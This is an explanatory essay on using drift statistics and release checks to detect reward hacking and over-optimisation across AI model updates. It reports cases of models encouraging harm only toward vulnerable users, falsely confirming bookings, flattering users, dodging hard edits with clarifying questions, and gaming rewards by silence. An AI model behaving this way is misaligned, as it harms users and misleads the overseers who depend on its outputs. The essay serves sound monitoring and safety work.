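In one experiment, the two groups of users differed only in their favourite colour. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue. In another experiment, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users. Comparing only first replies might miss some of this harm, so a developer would have to compare whole conversations.

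An invented starting rate can illustrate what the statistics would probably have shown in the 2% experiment. Suppose the reference model encourages harm in one reply in 1,000, and the updated model always encourages it with the vulnerable 2% but is otherwise unchanged.

| Statistic | Probable reading |
|---|---|
| KL on vulnerable users' prompts | 6.9 nats |
| KL averaged over all prompts | 0.14 nats |
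| Pooled PSI with a bin for harmful encouragement | 0.06 |
| Pooled squared MMD, kernel that separates only harmful from other replies | 0.0008 |

Diversity measures over all users would barely change, because 98% of users get the same replies as before. Even a pooled PSI with a bin for the exact behaviour that changed stays below 0.1. If the developer sorts prompts by KL, the vulnerable users' prompts come first, provided the test includes such users. When language models are used to judge the replies, Williams and colleagues similarly recommend inspecting outputs on the prompts used in training, because prompts from elsewhere may lack the cues that trigger the harm.

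In the booking experiment, they tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped reporting bookings it had not made, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. PSI with a bin for false confirmations would probably have shown that bin returning to normal, which a developer could mistake for a complete repair.

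Adding general safety data to the training also made the therapy-style model appear safer in tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but the model remained about as harmful towards vulnerable users.

### The GPT-4o flattery update

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT‑4o more flattering, shows how real users' approval can become weaker evidence of quality. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, it explained at greater length that the update had combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

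OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

The live test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and usage. Because the update had also been trained on thumbs ratings, a good result in this test was weak evidence of better quality. Two days after the release, the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, before rolling back the update.

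Neither account gives drift statistics, so the values below are again inferred. Some testers had noticed a change in tone and style, which suggests that KL divergence and MMD would have been clearly above zero. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and values that high may have been routine. PSI would probably have risen if the company had counted replies that agreed with or praised the user, but choosing that feature would have required the same foresight as writing a test for sycophancy. Diversity could have risen or fallen, because flattery can make the openings of replies more alike while the rest of each reply varies with the user's opinions.

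Some of the harm may not have changed even the number of agreeing replies. Suppose an assistant used to endorse 60% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, and now endorses 40% of each. With equal numbers of good and bad plans, the overall rate stays at 40%, but an endorsement no longer helps the user distinguish good plans from bad ones. The average per-prompt KL divergence between the old and new assistants is only 0.09 nats.

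### Clarifying questions and goblins

Composer, the coding model in the editor Cursor, is a more recent example of a model whose output changed in meaning. Cursor trains Composer on real users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A clarifying question normally suggests that a request is ambiguous, but these questions also let the model avoid difficult work.

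In this case the mix did change, because the share of replies with edits fell. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and corrected the reward. PSI on whether a reply contained an edit would probably have detected the fall, as would MMD with a kernel based on the same feature. Per-prompt KL would probably have been highest on the risky requests. The effect on diversity is uncertain. If Composer had also stopped asking questions about ambiguous requests, the two changes could have cancelled out in the pooled counts.

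Another behaviour that Composer learned shows why developers should calculate statistics before filtering the data. Cursor's training originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. A drift statistic calculated on the remaining examples would have missed every case of this behaviour, but a simple count of invalid calls in the unfiltered logs would probably have revealed it.

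Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed when models are trained on live use, because real users are trying to get something done and are less likely than a benchmark to accept a bad output. This argument is persuasive for failures that users notice, such as a missing edit, but less so for the kind of faulty program that Wen and colleagues studied, which evaluators approved after up to ten minutes of testing.

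The increase in goblin mentions in OpenAI's models is a contrasting case, because counting a word was enough to reveal it. It also suggests that a behaviour rewarded on a few prompts may spread to others. OpenAI applied the reward that favoured creature metaphors only under the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased there during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. If harmful behaviour spread similarly, pooled statistics would be more likely to detect it than the experiment with vulnerable users suggests. However, the other users in that experiment rated harmful encouragement poorly, which taught the model to avoid it with them. OpenAI describes no comparable penalty on goblins at the time.

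## Successive updates and the choice of reference

A support company that updates its assistant monthly soon has several earlier versions to choose from as its reference. It can compare the new version with the last release, the original model before any tuning on ratings, or a fixed version it trusts because staff tested it thoroughly.

Comparing a model with the previous release isolates the effect of the latest update, which makes an abrupt change easy to trace. But the previous release then becomes the standard for normal behaviour, even if it was already faulty. If last month's update taught the assistant to confirm rejected refunds and this month's changes nothing, every drift statistic is zero, whereas the statistics rise if this month's update removes the habit.

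Comparing an updated model with the original measures the total change across all updates, so slow drift shows up. The total also includes every deliberate improvement, and after a year these improvements may account for most of the measured shift.

A low divergence is most meaningful when the reference is a trusted version, because any guarantee based on a small divergence is only as good as the reference. A trusted version also becomes outdated, because updates that teach the assistant new facts, such as a courier's new deadline, increase the divergence from it. The company can adopt a newer version as the reference after another full round of testing, but if it replaced the reference automatically at every release, the reference would always be the previous release.

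### Ten small updates

Suppose the proxy scores of the original model's replies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each update multiplies the probability of every reply by exp(δ · score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This moves the distribution of scores up by δ without changing its spread. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so each update has a KL of δ²/2 from the version before it. After k updates the mean has moved by kδ, and

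KL(πₖ ‖ π0) = k²δ²/2.

This is also the KL over whole replies, because the density ratio depends only on the score. With δ = 0.316, each update has a KL of 0.05 nats. The last column of the table gives the share of replies that score above 3.16, which is about one in 1,300 for the original model.

| Updates | KL from last release | KL from original | Replies scoring above 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
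| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 50% |

A company that compares each version only with the last release gets ten readings of 0.05 nats. They add up to 0.5 nats, a tenth of the true distance. If the proxy overrates the highest-scoring replies, half of the replies customers receive are now overrated, and no single reading indicated this.

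Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth within single training runs, which fits this pattern and suggests the steps kept going in much the same direction.

A company's monthly updates may be less consistent in direction. If each of the ten updates shifted a different, independent feature of the replies, the total would be only 0.5 nats. If five updates moved the scores up and the next five moved them back, the total would be zero. Ten readings of 0.05 nats are therefore compatible with any total from 0 to 5 nats in this model. Updates that all train on the same kind of user rating probably share a direction, so their total would be nearer 5 nats.

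How fast the KL from the original grows also depends on the training method. Suppose the company trains the assistant each month to imitate its own best-of-4 replies. Choosing the best of four replies that were each already the best of four gives the best of 16, so five months amount to best-of-1,024. The KL from the original is then 5.9 nats, while the five monthly readings of 0.64 add up to 3.2. The KL from the original grows faster than the sum of the monthly readings, but more slowly than the square of the number of updates.

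Recording both distances shows an update's direction relative to the earlier drift. In the example with normal scores, suppose an eleventh update also has a KL of 0.05 nats from the last release. The distance from the original rises from 5 to 6.05 nats if the update continues the drift, rises to 5.05 if it changes something unrelated, and falls to 4.05 if it reverses the drift.

### Why KL distances do not add

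Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. KL divergence does not. For an original model π0 and two successive updates, π1 and π2,

KL(π2 ‖ π0) = KL(π2 ‖ π1) + average over π2's replies of log(π1/π0).

The last term is an average over π2's replies, while the KL of the first update averages the same quantity over π1's replies. If the second update makes the same replies more likely as the first did, the last term is larger than that KL. In the example with normal scores it is 0.15 nats instead of 0.05, which is why the model is 0.20 nats from the original after two updates.

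The discrepancy can be much larger for rare behaviour. Suppose the original assistant wrongly confirms a refund in 1 reply per million, the second version in 1 per 1,000, and the third in 1 per 10. All other replies keep their relative frequencies. The KL is 0.006 nats for the first update and 0.37 nats for the second, but 1.06 nats between the third version and the original.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, worked out how large the total can get if all three distributions are normal. For two small steps of ε₁ and ε₂, the ceiling is about

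ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂),

which is the square of √ε₁ + √ε₂. The square roots of small KLs can therefore add up, as they do in the example and as Gao and colleagues assumed for repeated rounds of feedback training. For larger steps the ceiling is higher. By the exact formula, it is 0.23 instead of 0.20 for two steps of 0.05 nats, and 8.1 instead of 4 for two steps of 1 nat.

A language model's replies do not follow a normal distribution, and in general the monthly readings put no ceiling on the total distance from the original model. For the false refund confirmations, adding the square roots would give a total of 0.47 nats, less than half the true value. The company therefore has to measure the distance directly against the original model. A cap on the density ratio for each update does limit the total change, but that limit grows quickly with the number of updates. If each update can at most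 double the probability of any reply, ten updates can still make a reply 1,024 times as likely.

### References that move during training

The KL penalty inside a training run needs a reference too, and some developers replace that reference as training proceeds. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the penalty can come to dominate the training objective, so the model barely changes. It therefore periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at fixed intervals while teaching a model to reason more briefly, because a model that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

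After each reset, the KL in the training log starts again from zero. A developer who reads only the log sees the distance since the last reset and could miss most of the drift.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives how resets change the optimal model. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty weight, so i rounds with the same reward have the same optimum as one round with a penalty weight of β/i. For example, ten rounds at a weight of 0.5 allow as much optimisation as one round at 0.05.

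In the paper's experiments, resets often improved quality rather than simply causing over-optimisation. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries.

| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
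| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Weakening the penalty without resets did not match these results for the smaller Pythia model, even though both methods should have the same optimum. The researchers think the path taken during training explains the difference. With enough training between resets, the model settled where small changes to its weights barely affected the proxy score, and there the proxy also agreed better with the gold model. The advantage largely disappeared on AlpacaFarm, a set of more general instructions, where resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two. Still, the summarisation results are a reason not to treat distance from the original model as harmful in itself.

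The experiment by Wolf and colleagues with four rounds of feedback training shows the danger of a moving reference more clearly. They started each round from the original model, the last round's model, or a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights. A blended start was already far from the original model, but the KL penalty measured only the distance from the blend. Quality improved steadily on average, but blending could not correct the runs that had over-optimised most severely. If a company compared each new model only with its last release, a severely over-optimised release would become the standard for judging the next one.

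Restarting every round from the original model avoids this build-up but makes comparisons with the last release harder to interpret. Successive releases are then trained separately from the same starting model, so they may differ a lot because of chance differences between their training runs, even if both are equally far from the original.

### Distance from the original and forgotten skills

An update can also make a model forget skills it was not meant to change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a statistic that predicts this forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reached similar performance on the new task with much less forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

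KL(π0 ‖ π) best predicted the loss. It is measured on prompts from the new task, so the developer doesn't need test questions for every skill the model might lose. Other candidates, such as the size of the weight changes, did not consistently track forgetting. In a small image classifier trained to separate odd from even digits, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about pictures of clothing. For the language models, it explained 71%. Lambert calls the measure a powerful instrument and cites the 96%, but that figure comes from the toy image task.

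Shenfeld and colleagues also used the digit task to test whether forgetting depended on KL or on the training method. They calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distribution the model learns matters more than how it learns it.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The paper estimated KL from only 100 examples, and noise in those estimates may have weakened the correlation.

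For the support company, these results favour keeping the original model as a reference, since comparing a new model with a release that has already lost a skill won't show the loss. But forgetting is a different problem from over-optimisation. In their reinforcement learning, Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded the model for succeeding at the task, whereas a model trained on a worse proxy could learn to exploit it while retaining every old skill. They also studied single rounds of training rather than long series of updates.

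### References that imitate trusted people

Even the original model may not deserve much trust. It has usually learned by imitating text that people wrote, and it is those people we trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an updated model close to the original does not guarantee that it will behave as those people would.

Suppose the company's staff never confirm a rejected refund, but a model trained on their replies does so once in 200 replies. If the model otherwise matches the staff, KL(staff ‖ model) is only 0.005 nats, so the model looks like an excellent imitation. An updated version that behaves identically has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the staff, because it sometimes does what they never do. Training by imitation keeps KL(staff ‖ model) low, but KL in that direction hardly penalises a model for adding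 behaviour that the staff never show.

The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, with more weight on simpler ones. According to the theorem, an agent in a situation unlike any before can pursue its proxy almost perfectly while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on how simple the proxy and the new situation are to describe.

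Any hypothesis about the staff can be altered by adding a clause that says they will do whatever maximises the proxy once a certain new event happens. Both versions fit all past data equally well. If the clause adds Δ bits to the hypothesis's description, the altered version has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. An agent that acts on the clause then has a KL of at most Δ · log 2 nats. (The paper gives a looser limit, Δ/log 2.) For a 20-bit clause this is about 14 nats, however long the agent continues. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

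Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and received a higher reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit in more replies and so earned more rewards. It used most of its budget early in the conversation. After that, staying silent added little divergence from the base model, because the base model predicted more silence once the conversation already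 contained some.

In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

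A KL of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that its reference model does in one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. They could not measure this, because nobody knows the probabilities behind the human text. The experiment does not confirm the theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal imitator and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The results come from six of the seven agents trained. The researchers discarded the other one because it had learned to earn much less reward.

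Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference as a remedy. It keeps several plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one model of the staff gives a farewell a probability of 10% and another gives it 0.1%, the reference uses 0.1%. The probabilities then total less than 1, and the system uses the remainder to ask a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, an agent's KL from this reference is at least as large as its KL from the people, so a small KL from the reference means the agent is close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a simple group of models as a substitute where failures could be catastrophic.

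Imitative references can also fail in the opposite way, by being too certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted neural networks to demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the networks predicted a single action with almost no spread, so even a harmless departure from that action could produce a very large KL. Suppose the updated policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and their mean differs from the reference's by 0.1. The KL is 0.5 nats if the reference has the same spread, but 97 nats if its standard deviation has shrunk to 0.01. A language model that the company fitted to a few hundred staff replies might be overconfident in the same way, and the KL would then be high even for good answers to unfamiliar questions.

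## Turning the statistics into an alarm

Once the support company has chosen a reference, it has to decide what to measure before each release and which results should delay the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a procedure the company could adapt. OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. They search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, estimate how common the known kinds will be, and check the estimates after release. The company could calculate drift statistics on replies generated this way.

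### A release check in six steps

1. Fix the prompts. The company samples recent conversations, with any memory and tool results the assistant received, and gives both models the same set. Invented test questions are a poor substitute because models can recognise them. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of simulated ones.
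2. Sample both models. Each writes several replies per prompt, with the same software and sampling settings, and the company keeps every reply. A second batch from the reference model shows what the statistics look like when nothing has changed.
3. Compute per-prompt and pooled statistics. If the per-prompt distances are high and the pooled ones low, the models probably give similar replies to different prompts.
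4. Split the results by user group and topic. A random sample of 1,000 prompts contains only about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of users, so the company should sample small groups more heavily.
5. Compare the readings with thresholds that the company set before seeing them.
6. Inspect. A high reading is a reason to read replies, not to reject the update automatically. The company should also read some replies when every reading is low, because some serious declines barely affect the statistics.

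OpenAI's largest forecasting error shows why the second step needs care. Its researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but after release the rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, their largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

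### Thresholds from harmless updates

The company cannot tell from a customary cut-off, such as 0.25 for the population stability index, how often a harmless update would exceed it. It can find out by measuring harmless updates. It takes a training recipe that produced a good release, repeats it 19 times with different random seeds, and calculates the statistic for each run. If a new update is no different from these runs, its reading is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. An alarm that goes off only above the highest of the 19 readings therefore has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

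A 1% false-alarm rate would take 99 harmless runs, which few companies can afford. A company with only nine harmless past releases can't get the rate below 10%. It may have to accept a fairly high false-alarm rate or use cheaper runs on a smaller model, whose readings may not apply to the larger one.

The choice of runs matters as much as their number. Runs that differ only in their seed vary only because training is random, so a threshold based on them will flag almost any deliberate change, including an improvement. Past releases include deliberate changes and give a more realistic threshold, but the company needs independent evidence that those releases were good. It should never set the threshold by rerunning the recipe under test, because if that recipe over-optimises, all its runs will probably do so, and the new model will look normal among them.

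With many statistics, the company can standardise each one across all 20 runs and record each run's highest standardised value. An alarm that goes off only when the new update has the highest of these 20 values has a false-alarm rate of 5% for the whole set of statistics.

Thresholds for live traffic also have to allow for variation while a single model is deployed. OpenAI's researchers found that the median variation in misbehaviour rates during one model's deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, although the opposite was true for the behaviours that varied most. Updates to the system prompt during deployment confound this comparison, but a company that expects constant readings from a fixed model will probably get many false alarms.

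### Repeated checks

If the company checks twelve harmless updates a year at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. That may be acceptable if a false alarm takes only an afternoon of reading to resolve. The problem is worse if the company keeps checking one release as new data arrive and acts on the first alarm, because each check is another chance for noise to cross the threshold.

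In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard test designed to give false alarms 10% of the time. The share of runs with a false alarm was 10% when they applied the test once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but quickly rose above that when they repeated the test as data came in.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. For example, the i-th check can get a share of 6/(π²i²), because these shares never add up to more than 1, however many checks there are. With 5% to divide, the first check gets 3% and the twelfth only 0.02%, so later checks can detect only large changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. This accounts for the overlap between successive looks at the same data, and in their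 simulation it gave tighter bounds than the divided test at every sample size.

### How many alarms are real

Most alarms may be false even if the statistic is good, because over-optimised updates are uncommon. If 50 of 1,000 updates (5%) are over-optimised, an alarm that catches 80% of them and also flags 10% of the harmless updates will go off correctly 40 times and wrongly 95 times, so only about 30% of its alarms will be real.

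| Over-optimised updates caught | Harmless updates flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Over-optimised share of unflagged updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% | 1.1% |
| 48% | 10% | 24 | 95 | 20% | 3.0% |

The last row is closer to what the traffic experiments suggest. A statistic with an AUROC of 81%, one of the better results there, catches about 48% of problematic models at a 10% false-alarm rate, assuming its readings for problematic and other models are normally distributed with the same spread. If that alarm doesn't go off, the chance that an update is over-optimised falls only from 5% to 3%.

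The 5% is an assumption, and the company will rarely know the true share of over-optimised updates. If it is only 1%, then 7% of the alarms raised under the first row's settings are correct.

With monthly updates and the first row's error rates, the company would get about three alarms in two years, one of them real. It can easily afford to investigate all three, but blocking all three releases would be expensive. If the investigation confirms 90% of real alarms and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, 88% of the confirmed alarms are real. This assumes that the investigation's errors are independent of the statistic's, so the investigation should do more than recalculate a similar distance.

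### When the alarm is also a penalty

Some training programs hold KL divergence near a target by raising the penalty weight β when KL is above the target and lowering it when KL is below. With a target of 10 nats, KL stays near 10 whether the assistant is learning to trace parcels or to end conversations, so a flat KL curve shows only that this adjustment is working.

When training adjusts the penalty weight β to hold KL at a target, β is more informative than KL. At the optimum, β equals the extra proxy score gained from one more nat of KL. If β suddenly rises while KL stays at its target, the model may have learned a new way to raise the proxy score. The rise doesn't show whether customers benefit, but the developer can use it to decide when to read some replies.

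Wang and colleagues argue that any measure used as a training penalty or stopping signal comes under optimisation pressure, while measures applied only after training do not. However, a release check can bring the pressure back if developers keep revising a model until it passes. For example, if each over-optimised version has a 20% chance of passing the check, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is 89%.

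The company should therefore record every attempt, use fresh prompts for the final check, and keep at least one statistic out of both training and the choice between versions. If KL is the penalty, a kernel statistic computed on refund decisions could be the alarm. The two statistics are not fully independent, since a tight limit on KL also limits how far refund decisions can move. A loose limit, however, still allows many false confirmations.

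### Labels where the density ratio is high

If a behaviour occurs in one reply in 100, a random sample of 300 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Reviewers must also recognise the example, and if they notice only half of the false refund confirmations they read, they need about 600 replies for the same chance of catching one. If the behaviour occurs at that rate only in replies to 2% of users, a random sample needs about 15,000 replies for a 95% chance of containing an example, while a sample drawn only from that group still needs 300.

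Density ratios can reduce this work. In the earlier example, false confirmations rose from one reply in 10,000 to one in 100, which adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the log ratio of each such reply. Other changes in wording make the log ratios of all replies vary. If that variation is normal with a standard deviation of 2 nats, a threshold 4.6 nats above the average for ordinary replies is exceeded by about 1% of ordinary replies and half of the false confirmations. About a third of the replies above the threshold are then false confirmations. Reading eight of these replies gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one false confirmation, and the company would need to generate only about 500 replies to get eight above the threshold.

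With a standard deviation of 4 nats, only 4% of the replies above the line are false confirmations, and reviewers would have to read about 75 replies. A large change in style therefore makes the ranking much less useful. The company can reduce the noise by comparing only replies to the same kind of request or by ranking them on the tokens that state a decision. It should also read the reference model's replies with the lowest density ratios, since warnings that the updated model no longer gives would appear there.

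Replies chosen this way are not typical, so the company has to correct their failure rate to estimate the rate for all replies. From 10,000 replies, it might label all 155 above the line and a random 150 of the remaining 9,845. If reviewers find 50 failures in the first group and one in the second, the raw failure rate is 17%. But each labelled reply in the second group represents about 66 replies, so the estimated total is 50 + 66 = 116 failures, or 1.2% of all replies. This estimate is imprecise because more than half of it comes from a single reply.

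The company can use representative labels to track the gap between the proxy score and an independent score, which comes from people or from a judge that wasn't used in training. Both scores should be expressed in standard deviations across the reference model's replies. The gap can grow even while the service improves, because ordinary noise in the proxy makes quality rise more slowly than the proxy score. The warning sign is an independent score that stops rising, and then falls, while the proxy score continues to rise.

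### Testing for harm instead of change

Some statisticians argue that an alarm should ignore shifts that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas start with labelled examples from normal conditions and calculate an upper bound on the model's average loss there. As new labelled examples arrive, they update a lower bound on the current average loss. The alarm goes off when

lower bound on current loss > upper bound on normal loss + tolerance.

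The method requires a loss with a fixed range, such as 0 for a good reply and 1 for a bad one. It makes no assumption about how the data change and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

One experiment used distorted images of handwritten digits to test whether a classifier's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Only one distortion, moving the digit within the image, was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest to a person. A test that detects any change in the data could also have flagged the harmless distortions.

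Podkopaev and Ramdas designed the method for a fixed model applied to new data, but the support company can use it for a new model run on fixed prompts by comparing the two models' losses. The choice of loss is crucial, because if the company counts thumbs-down ratings, it is testing the proxy again. Precision also limits the method. With 1,000 labelled examples from normal conditions, Podkopaev and Ramdas had a margin of about 2.5 percentage points on the normal loss alone, which is too wide to detect a one-point rise in false confirmations.

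Larger harms are quicker to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related procedure whose expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to predict the first model's errors, in place of new labels. The predictor explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but it only had to separate large errors from small ones. At the chosen thresholds it caught 40% to 90% of the large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of its flags were wrong. The method's limit on false alarms holds only if the share of cases the predictor wrongly flags doesn't grow after deployment.

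This method would not work as a release check on fixed prompts, because the predictor reads only the prompt and would make the same predictions for any version of the model. The company could train a predictor that also reads the reply, but this would be another learned judge of quality, with errors that an updated model might exploit.

A compromise uses a few true labels to correct many cheap ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the loss, in its simplest form, as

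average loss according to the judge + average of (true loss − judge's loss) on the labelled cases.

For example, if a judge marks 2% of replies as failures, but people who check 300 of the replies find nine more failures in them than the judge did, the estimate is 2% + 3% = 5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided the 300 replies were chosen at random. A better judge makes it more precise.

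Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered questions, with one true label and 15 judged answers per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average loss since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. The combined method therefore saved only about 30 labels, and both alarms came more than 200 steps late. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the combined method raised its alarm at about step 450. The delay is partly because the average includes the good early period, so a company should start a new average at each release.

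### What developers report between versions

After its sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to consider blocking releases over hallucination, deception, reliability or personality issues on the basis of proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when live tests looked good. This gives more weight to the kind of evidence that OpenAI had overruled in April. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional trial phase for some updates.

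OpenAI's 2026 system cards, which describe a model's safety tests, mostly compare versions by how often they fail in known ways. The GPT-5.5 card estimates how often the model's outputs would violate OpenAI's policies in real use, before other safeguards act. The GPT-5.6 card forecasts changes in failure rates by simulating deployment. It also notes that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards, so readers comparing cards could mistake a change of snapshot for drift.

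The evidence for these forecasts is encouraging but limited. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least half, OpenAI's researchers predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately challenging prompts. Across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming nothing would change. They are also likely to miss very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

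For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test to compare scores on challenging prompts with those of the previous production model. This test counts only the prompts that one model passes and the other fails, and checks whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. Scores fell significantly for gore (from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806). Unlike a distance, this comparison shows which model did worse. OpenAI continues to monitor these categories after launch.

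The test can miss large changes when there are few prompts. The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.943, but the drop was not statistically significant. The published extremism scores are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that there were 53 prompts and the new model failed three. Even five new failures and no improvements would give a p-value of 0.06, so the failure rate could rise from zero to 9% without a significant result. In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says models perform comparably when it finds no significant difference between them. Testing whether the difference is within a stated tolerance would give better evidence for that claim.

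Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual decline. Across four Instant versions, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, the score for avoiding sexual content involving minors fell from 0.924 to 0.908, then to 0.845 and 0.810. The card does not mark the last fall, of 0.035, as significant, and reports no significance test for the total fall of 0.114.
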